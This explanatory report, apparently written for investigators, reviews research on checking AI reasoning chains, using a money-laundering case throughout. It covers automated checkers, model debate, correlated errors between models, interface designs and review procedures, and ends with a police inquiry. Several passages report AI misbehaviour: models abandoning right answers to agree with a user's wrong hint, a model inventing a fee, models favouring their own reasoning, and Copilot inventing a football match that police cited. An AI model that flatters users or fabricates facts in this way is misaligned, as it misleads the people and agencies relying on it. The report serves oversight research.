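The definitions refer to "reasonable" variations, a word Vardi and Sedoc deliberately leave undefined. They point out that philosophers have built useful theories on equally loose ideas, such as how "close" one possible situation is to another. Their one firm condition is that people must judge whether a variation is reasonable without considering whether it changes the recommendation.

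This is a bigger weakness in casework than in philosophy, because the list of variations determines the category of warrant. If the investigator had left the genuine invoice off the list, the recommendation to escalate would have risen from conditional to basic warrant. Vardi and Sedoc concede that no list can be complete and that gaps can only make warrant look stronger than it is. They suggest using knowledge of the field and letting decision-makers add their own variations. An investigator who already suspects the caterer is less likely to think of innocent explanations, so a colleague who finds an innocent explanation more likely should help write the list before anyone runs the tests.

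The validation also used only choices between two options, which Vardi and Sedoc name as a limit. They note that one can sometimes break a larger choice into a series of pairs. In the catering case, "escalate or close" leaves out a third option that may be the best, asking the owner for documents first. The investigator could test this option against each of the other two, which would bring the total to three certificates instead of one.

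Each question in the validation was also a single sentence, and a variation usually changed a word or two. A 3,000-page case file contains far more facts that could matter, and a few T2 tests will cover only a small part of them. No one in the study made decisions using a certificate. Vardi and Sedoc leave that to future research, which they say will be difficult because the certificate is most useful where nobody knows the right answer, and without a known answer it is hard to show that the certificate improved a decision.

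## Can another AI model check the reasoning?

Checking a chain claim by claim can take a person hours, and a conclusion that stays the same through every rewording can still be wrong. A second AI model can read the same chain in seconds, so an agency may want to use one as a checker. Developers have tried several designs, mostly on problems with known answers so that they could count the checker's mistakes.

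### Scoring every step

The simplest checker splits a chain into steps and scores how well the evidence and the earlier steps support each one. Some developers train special models for this, known as process reward models. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Verify Before You Commit*, score each step from 0 to 1, flag those below 0.5 and summarise the chain as:

share of unsupported steps = flagged steps ÷ all steps

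For the catering chain, a checker that has the case file might score S1 at 0.95, S2 at 0.8, S3 at 0.1 and S4 at 0.3, so half the steps would count as unsupported. The individual scores are more useful than the total, because the investigator can see from them that S3 and S4 need checking. But the ignored oven invoice gets no score, since no step mentions it.

Models also often fail to detect missing material. Park and colleagues gave their flawed chains to six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and asked about each chain as a whole. The models caught 70–94% of contradictions and 50–88% of hallucinations, but only 30–68% of omissions, compared with 39% of omissions for human readers. Repeating the question helped little. In a test with five attempts per chain, 58% of omissions went undetected in all five.

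The instruction made a large difference. The last column is a new calculation, which assumes that one chain in five contains an omission:

| Instruction to the checker | Omissions caught | Clean chains wrongly flagged | Chance of an omission if the checker finds nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| General question about errors | 31% | 20% | 18% |
| Defines the types of error | 79% | 20% | 6% |
| Looks specifically for omissions | 90% | 50% | 5% |

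With the third instruction, the checker catches the most errors but also flags half of all sound chains. Defining the errors makes it better at telling flawed chains from sound ones, with a d′ of about 1.6 against 1.3. As in the test with human readers, though, the omissions were steps missing from a short argument rather than documents missing from a long file.

### A model that audits itself before acting

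An AI agent may store a conclusion and act on it, so an early mistake can affect everything it does later. Yuan and colleagues built a system, SAVER, that audits the reasoning first:

1. The model writes four chains in different styles, for example one that states its assumptions first and one that starts from the evidence.
2. The software picks two chains with different structures.
3. The model checks them for six faults: missing assumptions, unmet preconditions, unjustified inferences, circular reasoning, contradictions and overgeneralisations.
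4. It rewrites only the faulty steps and checks again, for up to ten rounds.
5. The agent acts on the better chain and stores it.

In one example, the model had to find how many people an arena seats. In one reasoning chain, it estimated 3,500–4,000 and settled on 3,700. The audit flagged this as an unjustified inference, and the repaired chain had to take the number from a source.

The researchers compared SAVER with simpler methods on questions that require facts from several sources. These results are for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model:

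| Method | Chains with no fault found | Exactly right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chain of thought | 24.9% | 38.3% |
| Debate among models | 36.7% | 43.1% |
| SAVER without the audit | 42.7% | 43.8% |
| Full SAVER | 81.4% | 43.7% |

The audit nearly doubled the share of reasoning chains without a detected fault, but it did not make the answers more accurate. Some of the improvement also results from the method itself, because the repairs were guided by the same audit rules used to count the remaining faults.

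This could make matters worse for an investigator, because a wrong conclusion with a repaired chain has fewer flaws to notice. The six faults don't include ignoring a document, so a repaired catering chain might drop S3 and still leave out the invoice. An agency that uses such a system should keep both the original chain and the repaired one.

### An auditor that does not know the answer

A model that checks its own work may repeat its own mistakes. Chang and Geng (2026), in *RAudit*, use a separate auditor from a different model family:

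1. A model writes a chain and an answer.
2. The auditor reads them without knowing the right answer. It scores whether the conclusion follows, whether evidence supports the claims, whether the chain considers alternatives, and whether the evidence suits the causal question.
3. If the combined score is below 0.8, the auditor criticises the chain.
4. The model revises its work, for up to five rounds.

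The causal score covers a common mistake in casework, which is treating a correlation as a cause. Even if launderers often keep deposits under the threshold, that doesn't establish why this caterer did. The auditor needs no answer key, so the method can also be used on an ambiguous case.

Chang and Geng first tested the audit on 500 school mathematics problems, each with a confident but wrong hint from the user. The hints lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B from 96.2% to 90.2%, and the audit raised it to 96.6%. In one problem, the model added 20 and 25, got 45, and then answered 50 to agree with the user. The auditor pointed out the mismatch, and the model changed its answer back to 45.

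The results were much worse on 1,000 short causal stories, each with a trap such as a hidden common cause. Under social pressure, models switched from right answers to wrong ones in 30.1% of cases, compared with 2.1% in mathematics. The most demanding audit raised accuracy by 9.7 percentage points for Llama 3.3 and 8.0 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but lowered it by 2.2 for GPT-4o, a drop that could be due to chance. Even when the auditor detected an error, the model failed to correct it about half the time.

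Authoritative criticism worked better than polite criticism in mathematics. On the causal stories, it made GPT-3.5 abandon right answers 14.8 points more often without correcting any more wrong ones. The criticisms in the mathematics comparison differed in more than tone. In one example, the polite auditor repeated the user's wrong figure and suggested that a fee might be missing, and the model then invented the fee.

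The measured effect of criticism also depended on the judge. Criticism seemed to produce a net gain of 30 right answers when GPT-4o judged Claude 3.5 Sonnet's responses, but it produced a net loss of 11 when the stronger GPT-5.2 judged the same responses.

Every kind of audit failed on another 51 causal cases, with every model. The reasoning in these cases was well structured but biased throughout, so the auditor had no mismatch to point out. A fluent argument that money was laundered could be similarly hard to audit if it never considers legitimate trade. The models in these tests are old, and current ones may resist pressure better. Until someone tests that, an auditor's objection is a good reason for the investigator to open the file, but not to let the model change its verdict unsupervised.

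### Dividing the steps among programs, models and people

Huang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *TRUST*, send different parts of a chain to different checkers. Their system prepares a chain in five steps:

1. Sort its content into five levels, from the overall goal down to single operations.
2. Cut each level into small segments and rate their difficulty.
3. Record which segments depend on, support or contradict others.
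4. Assign each segment to a program, a model or a person.
5. Assemble everything into a map of the argument and check it.

Several checkers then vote on each segment without seeing one another's votes or knowing which model wrote it. In the catering case, a program could add up the deposits, a model could compare S3 with the wire record, and a person could judge whether the pattern looks deliberate.

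On 200 chains with annotated steps, the system was right 72.4% of the time, compared with 68.7% for a majority vote among models and 67.7% for the best single model. It did better in a test with people, scoring 0.89 on F1 (a measure combining precision and recall, out of 1), while people alone scored 0.77 and no single model exceeded 0.50. But that test involved only 15 doctoral students in computer science and ten school mathematics problems.

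Huang and colleagues also tested whether models favour their own reasoning. GPT-OSS-20B, working alone, approved its own reasoning more often than another model's, by 44 percentage points. The full system was fairer, as they claim, but it scored only 34.1%, compared with 60.9% for GPT-OSS-20B alone, so it was wrong about two thirds of the time.

The division of labour makes sense for casework, but the design hides most of the chain from each checker to protect the developer's secrets. Someone who sees only a segment about deposit sizes can't notice that no segment mentions the invoice. At least one person should therefore see the whole chain and the whole file.

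### Two models argue and a person decides

In a debate, one model has a reason to look for what the other left out. The usual procedure is:

1. The human judge gives an initial answer and a confidence rating.
2. Two copies of a model argue for opposite answers.
3. They reply to each other over several rounds, and in some versions the judge asks questions.
4. The judge answers again.

The usual comparison is a single adviser, a model that argues for one answer and is right half the time.

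*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on 121 claims about COVID-19. The judges were 68 people, half with mainstream views and half sceptical of them. GPT-4o argued with access to sources. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. With a single AI adviser, accuracy went from 61.4% to 60.0%. The adviser did the most damage when it was wrong and the judge had started out right. Only 49% of those judgements stayed right. Debate helped both groups, but its advantage over the adviser was clear only for people with mainstream views.

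A newer experiment used stronger debaters and less familiar questions. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 argue about scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life and supersonic aircraft. They arranged for about half the judges to start with a false general belief about the topic.

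| Judges | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| People, single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Groups of people, votes weighted by confidence after debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B, debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The gain for individuals is real, but they started below the 50% that guessing would give, and the percentages imply a group of about 92 people, too few to show that 57.6% is better than guessing. Voting did better, and discussion among the judges after the debate added nothing. The results for model judges were mixed (Claude Sonnet 4's drop could be chance), so an agency should not assume that a model can replace a human judge.

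Both experiments used questions with known answers, even where the public disagrees about those answers. In the catering case, citing the invoice and the festival note would help the model arguing for honest trade, if it had them. But a debate over two explanations can miss a third, because raising it helps neither side. In this case, the third explanation is that the takings were honest but kept below the threshold.

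### When more detail makes a checker too strict

People often accept more answers when they see a model's reasoning, but some models accept fewer. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five models approve or reject restaurant recommendations that had to meet criteria such as price, food and service. Half of the recommendations failed one criterion, and the evidence always included a customer review that revealed the fault.

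The researchers varied only the account of the work that came with each recommendation, from no account to an eight-step description that included a claimed recheck of the criterion at issue. The models caught at least 99% of the bad recommendations in every case. But they also rejected 39% of the good ones when they saw no account and 60% when they saw a detailed one. The detailed account made them more likely to reject recommendations in general, but hardly changed their ability to tell good from bad.

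Three models with downloadable weights accounted for most of the effect. One of them, Qwen3-Next-80B, rejected 96% of good recommendations, up from 58%, and its confidence was just as high when it was wrong. Two Claude models showed no clear change.

Much of the problem came from badly labelled evidence. When each review was labelled with its restaurant's name, Qwen3-Next-80B's rate with the longest account fell from 96% to 65%. About half of the remaining wrong rejections across the five models came from treating an unconfirmed criterion as a failed one. An investigator's checker therefore needs the manual audit's "cannot tell" verdict, which is the correct verdict for S3.

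The experiment does not show whether a detailed account would help to hide an error that no document in the file reveals.

### Why agreement between models adds little

When author and auditor agree, they may both be right, or they may have made the same mistake. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim:

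both accept = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose the author accepts 10% of false claims and the auditor 5%. Out of 1,000 false claims:

| Errors | Author accepts | Auditor accepts | Both accept | Author's errors that the auditor catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 100 | 50 | 5 | 95 |
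| Correlation of 0.25 | 100 | 50 | 21 | 79 |
| Fully shared | 100 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The auditor is equally accurate in each row, but ten times as many errors get past both models when they make the same mistakes. If the auditor also accepted 10% and made all the same errors, it would catch none of them. The middle row uses roughly the average correlation that Gorbett and colleagues measured between models' answers. They had the models judge fixed claims separately, and they suspect that errors overlap more when one model judges another's text.

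Other measurements also show that models share many errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend.

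Adding more auditors helps less than one might expect. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is roughly:

independent votes = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × average correlation)

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models had an average correlation of 0.39, making them equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports that 21 judges were equivalent to 2.6 independent votes. Using a different kind of automated judge may not solve the problem, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that the errors of language models and specialised decision models were correlated.

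Choosing an auditor from another company is still sensible, because models from the same family tend to make more similar errors. But the benefit can be small. When Gorbett and colleagues used models' internal activity to judge claims, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. Choosing a more accurate auditor may help more than choosing one from a different family.

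They also suggest putting a claim and its opposite to both models separately, which requires no answer key. If both models accept "the recipient has a trading history" and "the recipient has no trading history", each has made at least one mistake. But the check misses consistent errors, because two models that accept only the false claim also pass.

An incomplete file causes a similar problem. If the bank gives both models the deposits and the wire but not the invoice, they may well agree on laundering, however differently their developers trained them. Their agreement gives no information about evidence that neither received. An auditor that reads only the author's chain is even more limited, because it sees only what the author mentioned.

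### Who should check what

The evidence supports using automated checkers to find faults, while a person decides what the faults mean and looks for what is missing. An objection from a checker is useful because the investigator can check it. A pass is less useful, especially when the error would be an omission or when both models worked from the same file.

| Check | Who should do it | Where the evidence comes from |
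|---|---|---|
| Sums, dates and whether cited items exist | A program | Synthetic money-laundering alerts |
| Contradictions and invented details | A model with the file; a person opens the source | Everyday moral situations |
| Missing steps in the argument | A model with a definition of omission, then a person | Everyday moral situations |
| Documents the chain ignores or the file lacks | A person, perhaps with a model arguing the other side | No direct test |
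| Whether a pattern is deliberate, and what to do about it | A person | Debates on factual questions with known answers |

Several of the most encouraging results come from mathematics and may not carry over to investigations. These include the large recoveries in *RAudit* and the test of TRUST with human checkers. A wrong sum conflicts with something on the page, so an auditor can point to it and the author can correct it. On the causal stories, which are closer to casework, the same kind of audit helped some models but not others. SAVER's results come mostly from tasks that involve looking up facts, which is similar to checking a case file but not to deciding what the file means.

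None of these studies had working investigators use a checker on real cases. Before relying on one, an agency could test it on closed files by removing an exculpatory document from some of the reasoning chains and counting how often the checker flags the omission. The agency should then repeat the test with the document removed from the file too, because a checker that still confidently passes the reasoning is approving cases it cannot assess.

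## Which displays and working procedures make people check?

Even with automated checkers, an investigator still has to open the sources and look for what the chain of reasoning omits. A tool can display the reasoning in a way that makes this easier, and an agency's procedures can require it. Researchers have tested both approaches, mostly on students and paid volunteers. The results that matter are how many errors people caught and how many sound answers they wrongly rejected. People's preferences are a poor guide, because they often liked a format that made them worse at the task.

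### Plain steps, plans and sub-problems

Lim and colleagues recruited 50 people in university classes and showed them the same problem with its reasoning in six formats. GPT-5 had solved every problem correctly in all six formats. The researchers then planted a wrong calculation or a false premise in some of the reasoning chains and asked participants which step, if any, was wrong.

| Format | Favourite of | Sound chains wrongly flagged | Planted errors located |
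|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Plain step-by-step chain | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Majority chain out of several, with the rate of agreement | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
| Plan, then its execution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| Sub-problems solved in order | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| General template, then its application | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

Participants most often chose plans as their favourite format, but located only 57.1% of the errors in them. They located errors nearly as well in sub-problems as in plain chains, but raised the most false alarms with sub-problems. Even so, they most often named sub-problems as the format that made errors easiest to locate.

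The sample is small, and only two more people preferred plans than preferred plain chains. Each participant judged each format once in this part of the study, so the gap in false alarms may reflect the answers of only three or four people. The gap between plans and plain chains in errors located is less likely to be due to chance. Participants saw the same problem six times, which may have helped them find errors, since a false premise stands out to someone who has just read a sound version. The researchers planted no omissions, so the result doesn't show that plain steps would help anyone notice a missing oven invoice.

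Still, an investigator can easily ask any model for short numbered steps, and these results give no reason to ask for anything more elaborate.

### Graphs and interactive displays

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *GRAPHIONALE*, turned models' rationales into argument maps. Each claim becomes a box containing a few words, and coloured lines show which claims support or oppose others. The reader can open a box to see the full text. In their experiment, 204 people on Prolific each answered 15 questions. For each question, they gave a first answer, read a rationale as a map or as text, and could then change their answer. Five of the 15 rationales argued for a wrong answer.

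Whether maps helped depended on the task. On verbal logic puzzles, people who saw maps followed wrong rationales 14 percentage points less often than people who saw text. The difference was 20 points on the hard puzzles, with no clear difference on the easy ones. On visual pattern puzzles, maps did harm. People who saw them corrected wrong rationales 23 points less often and rejected right ones 19 points more often. Wang, Ma and colleagues suggest that a map of claims matches the structure of a verbal argument but draws attention away from the picture in a visual puzzle.

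Participants' ratings were the opposite of these results in both cases. Those given verbal puzzles were less satisfied with the maps than with text, and those given visual puzzles were more satisfied.

Most casework is closer to the verbal puzzles. A map of the catering chain would put escalation (S4) at the top, supported by the splitting of deposits (S2) and the recipient's supposed lack of history (S3). It would show no objections, which might prompt an investigator to ask why, but the experiment didn't test whether this happens. A map also contains only what the model wrote, so it would leave out the oven invoice.

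*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested three other displays on 125 undergraduates, using school mathematics problems. The first showed the reasoning one step at a time, the second set the steps out like lines of program code, and the third drew them as a graph. All three kept the problem on screen beside the reasoning and gave each quantity its own colour wherever it appeared.

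| Display | Judged the reasoning correctly | Located the wrong step | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Interactive steps | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Code-like lines | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

The differences in time could be due to chance, as could the differences in accuracy among the three interactive displays. Nine of every ten explanations contained an error, so someone who marked all of them wrong without reading would have scored 90% in the first column of results, better than any group. The figures for locating the wrong step are better evidence, because someone guessing would rarely pick that step.

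Plain text came last in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues but did best in the one by Lim and colleagues. Zhou and colleagues showed it as paragraphs, whereas Lim and colleagues divided even the plain version into steps. The interactive displays also saved readers from searching for the numbers they needed, which fits the proposal by Vasconcelos and colleagues that people check more when checking takes less effort. In casework, the closest equivalent would be a display that puts the cited passage next to each claim, so that the investigator can compare them without opening another file.

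*When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) describes ReasonDiag, a system for traces that can run to a hundred steps or more. It automatically checks factual claims by searching the web and tests inferences with a logic program. It then draws arcs from each suspect step to the later steps that depend on it. On 13 traces, it found 80% of the errors, but only 31% of the steps it flagged were wrong. GPT-5 with a simple prompt found 66% of the errors, and 43% of the steps it flagged were wrong.

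Sixteen people tried ReasonDiag and rated it 6.25 out of 7 on average for locating wrong steps. The study didn't compare it with another display, so it can't show that they found more errors than they would have in plain text. The system would also need changes before it could handle a case file, because it flags a factual claim as an error when it finds no source on the web, and most of a bank's records on a customer such as a caterer aren't online.

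### Judging before seeing the answer

Procedures can work with any display. Many of the procedures researchers have tested are cognitive forcing functions, an idea from medicine and aviation. Like a checklist, they interrupt a quick judgement and make the person think before continuing.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three procedures for making people check an AI's suggestions on 199 people recruited on Mechanical Turk. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. In some rounds, people saw its suggestion and explanation at once. In others, they had to decide before seeing the suggestion and could then revise their answer, or had to click a button to see it, or had to wait 30 seconds for it. All three procedures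 give people a chance to form their own answer, which they can then compare with the AI's.

| Choice of ingredient | Suggestion shown at once | One of the three procedures | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed a wrong suggestion | 64% | 48% | – |
| Chose correctly when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Chose correctly over all meals | 56% | 57% | 42% |

Over-reliance fell by a quarter, with no significant difference among the three procedures. But when the AI's suggestions were wrong, people with no AI did far better than either group that had it, so the procedures undid less than half of the harm from wrong suggestions. The procedures also didn't make people more accurate overall, which suggests that people used the right suggestions less. Participants found the system more complex when they had to follow one of the procedures.

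People who make their own judgement first can still over-trust a model. In the hiring experiment by Chen, Gao and Liang, all participants decided alone before seeing the model's recommendation, but reading its reasoning still made them use their private knowledge less.

Judging a case before seeing the model's answer probably helps least when the person and the model agree from the start, because comparing their answers can't reveal a mistake they share. An investigator who suspects the caterer and then reads a reasoning chain ending in "laundering" is in this position. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) left cases of initial agreement out of its analysis because people almost always kept their answer.

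Reading the evidence before the model's account of it may matter as much as deciding first. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) had 278 people rate four products after reading an AI summary of customer reviews and a set of actual reviews, in either order. The researchers rewrote some summaries to contradict the reviews. According to their statistical model, the summary moved people's attitudes by about 0.89 points on a five-point scale when they read it first, and by 0.39 when they read it after the reviews. The order hardly changed the influence of the reviews.

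The study looked at shopping, which is very different from casework, and it measured changes in attitude, not whether people ended up right. But an investigator who was going to read both the bank records and the model's summary of them anyway can read the records first with no extra work.

### Delays, partial explanations and reasoning on demand

A delay is the simplest procedure to add to a tool. When people said they trusted the AI highly, Srinivasan and Thomason made them wait ten seconds before accepting its advice. This reduced over-reliance and made their decisions more accurate. When trust was low, showing a message for ten seconds that the AI was thinking did not help.

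A ten-second delay can be long enough to reconsider a science question, but not to find an invoice in 3,000 pages of records. To help an investigator, a delay would have to allow time for a check, such as opening two of the cited documents before the tool lets them record a decision.

Partial explanations leave out some of the reasoning so that the reader has to work out the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) reports two experiments, one in which 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and one in which 210 corrected short texts. Partial explanations reduced over-reliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. Readers could check a full explanation quickly in both tasks, so withholding part of it had an obvious disadvantage. In casework, it would also be harder to tell whether a missing step was left out by design or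 was never part of the model's reasoning.

Showing the reasoning on demand is less risky because all of it stays available. The meal experiment is the closest test, but its button hid the AI's suggestion as well as the explanation, so it doesn't show what happens when people see the verdict and have to click for the reasons. Some would presumably never click. If a tool hides anything at first, the evidence better supports hiding the verdict.

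### Arguing against the recommendation

Srinivasan and Thomason also tested a procedure that changes with the person's trust. After each case, people rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. If the rating was above 8, the next recommendation came with reasons why it might be wrong, and if the rating was below 5, it came with reasons in its favour. This was meant to counter whichever mistake the person was more likely to make.

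They tested this on lay people answering school science questions and on doctors diagnosing synthetic patients, with 30 lay people or 20 doctors in each group. To begin with, the doctors' decisions varied with their trust in the AI. They accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

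When people's trust was high, showing them arguments against the recommendation reduced over-reliance by 10–23%, depending on the task. The combined total of over-reliance and under-reliance also fell, so people did not just become more dismissive. Showing the arguments every time worked less well. In one experiment with laypeople, it was worse than showing none, perhaps because people stopped reading the arguments closely.

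A final experiment replaced the simulated AI with a real but small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and lay people again answered science questions:

| | No change | Adapted to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Under-reliance when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Correct decisions at either extreme | 58.4% | 67.8% |

Because doctors took part, this is some of the most relevant evidence for investigators, but the procedure would be hard to copy. Participants learned the right answer after every case, so their trust had some basis. Investigators with ambiguous cases would have to rate their trust with little idea of how often the model had been right. Software can't easily estimate their trust either. The researchers tried five ways of inferring trust from people's earlier interactions, and all were poor at detecting when it was very high or low.

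Part of the benefit may come from waiting. When the AI gave supporting reasons, for example, people had to wait 15 seconds before deciding.

An agency could instead show the opposing argument whenever the investigator is about to accept a recommendation with serious consequences, such as closing an account. This rule is cruder but requires no rating. It would also keep the arguments fairly rare, which seems to be part of why they worked.

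### Asking about the model's assumptions

Another approach is to ask the investigator questions. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained an error. Before giving feedback, one group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan, and another had to say what would happen if the most important step failed. A third group did both, and a fourth did neither.

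The paper recommends the question about assumptions because the people who were asked it over-relied least and reported no extra mental effort. But its advantage was significant only against the "what if" group, which over-relied most. Neither group differed significantly from people who got no question. When the researchers adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, the result reversed, and the odds of giving accurate feedback were less than half as high for people asked about assumptions as for people who got no question. Participants thought the "what if" question was more helpful.

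An audit still includes looking for hidden assumptions, but this experiment provides no evidence that a pop-up question will make people find them.

### What to ask of the model

The model's own output can do some of the work of these procedures. An investigator, or the vendor of a tool, can instruct it to do four things:

- label each step as a fact, an inference or an assumption, and cite a passage for every fact
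- list the evidence it would expect to see but does not have
- make the strongest case for the best rival explanation
- give a level of confidence only if someone has checked that its confidence matches its accuracy on similar cases

Showing an argument for a rival conclusion has the most support from tests on people. In the Llama experiment, the model answered each question ten times, and the counter-argument was reasoning it had written for the other answer. An investigator who already repeats a question to test a conclusion can likewise read any run that disagrees with the majority. If every run recommends escalation, the investigator has to ask for the opposing case directly. The debate experiments also support hearing both sides.

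Tests on people mainly show that stated confidence can mislead. A sentence expressing certainty made readers accept more answers, whether or not the rationale was sound. In the meal experiment, when the AI was unsure, adding its confidence to the explanation made no significant difference. In a case like the caterer's, where nobody has measured the model's accuracy, it is best to leave out a percentage. A statement that the recommendation depends on whether the invoice is genuine would be more useful.

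The evidence for labels is weaker. Conklin and North (2026), in *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought*, propose a workspace that links each stage of the reasoning to its source text and keeps a running list of assumptions that later answers reuse. The user can endorse or dispute each one. This could matter in a long investigation, where a guess such as S3 might otherwise turn up weeks later as an established fact. They also suggest ranking steps for inspection:

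priority = uncertainty of the step × weight of the conclusions that depend on it

S3 would rank high on both counts. But Conklin and North call the formula a design hypothesis, and they are still evaluating their workspace against ordinary chat.

Labels also come from the model that made the mistakes. A model that invented the recipient's lack of trading history may well label it a fact, so the label is useful only if the investigator can see that the claim has no source passage attached.

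The money-laundering triage system by Torres and colleagues had a model list missing evidence for every alert, but no investigator used the system. Such a list is a reasonable starting point for a search but should not replace one, because the model may leave out a document it failed to consider.

### An order of work for one ambiguous case

The steps below combine these procedures with the audits and tests of stability. The last column gives the basis for each one.

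| Step | In the catering case | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the main evidence before any model output | Read E1–E4 | Order of reading changed shoppers' attitudes (Wang, Goyal and colleagues) |
| 2. Write down a first view and the reasons for it | "Probably laundering, because of the identical deposits" | Deciding first was one of three procedures that reduced over-reliance in lay people (Buçinca and colleagues) |
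| 3. Add relevant private knowledge to the file, with its source | Type up the interview with the festival organiser | Judgement alone |
| 4. Give the model the whole file and a neutral question, several times | Leave out "We already think the owner is laundering money" | Tests of models, not of investigators |
| 5. Ask for short numbered steps | S1 to S4, one claim each | Students located most errors in this format (Lim and colleagues) |
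| 6. Ask for labels, citations and a list of missing evidence | S3 has no passage to cite | Judgement alone |
| 7. Read the strongest case for each rival explanation | Honest takings, including honest takings kept below the threshold | Tests on lay people and doctors (Srinivasan and Thomason), and debates |
| 8. Check the claims the conclusion needs, then search the file for unused items | Look up the recipient; find the invoice and the festival note | Readers often miss omissions, but the search itself rests on judgement |
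| 9. Change the facts most in doubt and ask again | Genuine invoice, forged invoice | Tests of models on short questions |
| 10. Decide, and record which evidence changed the first view | "The supplier confirmed the sale" | Judgement alone |

Investigators read the rival explanations before they search so that they know what to look for. For example, someone who has just read the argument that the trade was honest knows to look for an invoice and a delivery note.

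Step 10 is meant to catch a change of mind without evidence. If the investigator first believed the festival organiser but ended by recommending escalation, the record should name the document that changed their mind. If the investigator can't name one, the model's argument may have led them to give the interview too little weight, and they should reconsider the interview.

The full order would take too long for most alerts. Steps 4 to 7 take the investigator little time apart from the reading, because the model does most of the work. Steps 1 and 8 are slow. If the file is too long to read, the investigator will have to form a first view from its index and a few original documents. That view will be less reliable, so the search in step 8 becomes more important. For a routine alert that the bank intends only to monitor, it may be enough to read the triggering transactions first, ask for one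 rival explanation and check the claim that matters most.

An investigator's first judgement offers the least protection when it matches the model's recommendation, which is also when it is tempting to stop checking. This is a good time to involve a colleague, who should complete steps 1 and 2 before seeing the chain or the investigator's notes.

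## What has gone wrong in real investigations, and what do the rules require?

Most evidence on how people rely on a model comes from experiments with volunteers. Investigators' mistakes seldom become public unless an official inquiry exposes them. Two inquiries did so in early 2026 with West Midlands Police, the force that covers Birmingham.

### The match that never took place

In autumn 2025 the force was planning for a football match on 6 November between Aston Villa, a Birmingham club, and Maccabi Tel Aviv, from Israel. It advised the city council's safety advisory group, which recommends conditions for large events, and the group decided to admit no away fans. One of the documents the force gave the group mentioned a 2023 match between Maccabi and West Ham United that never took place. Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, had generated the false reference.

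Cooke (2026), in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, gave the preliminary views of the police inspectorate in January. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) followed in February. Together they establish this order of events:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 October 2025 | An officer asks Dutch police about the disorder when Maccabi played Ajax in Amsterdam in 2024 |
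| 7 October | The force briefs the group in person |
| 10 October | A commander's letter to the group includes inaccurate claims about Amsterdam |
| 16 October | The group decides to admit no away fans |
| 24 October | The force gives the group a longer written report, which includes the invented match |
| 1 December | The chief constable denies to MPs that the match came from an AI search |
| 6 January 2026 | He denies it again |
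| 12 January | He writes to the MPs to say that it came from Copilot |

The invented match first appears in a report of 24 October, so it can't have caused the decision of 16 October. It could still have done harm, because the government wanted the group to look at other options, and the chair said the group would rely on the report for "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue". Copilot may also have had an earlier influence, since the Home Affairs Committee found that some information in the letter of 10 October also came from an AI search.

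The match was one of eight inaccuracies that Cooke listed in the report. Here are four of them:

| Claim in the report | What the inspectorate found |
|---|---|
| Maccabi last played in the UK against West Ham in November 2023 | There was no such match |
| The Dutch deployed 5,000 officers | Dutch police said 1,200; they had mentioned 5,000 in connection with a match in Paris |
| Maccabi fans threw members of the public into the river | Someone threw one Maccabi fan into a canal, apparently members of a pro-Palestinian group |
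| Several officers were injured | One officer lost some hearing |

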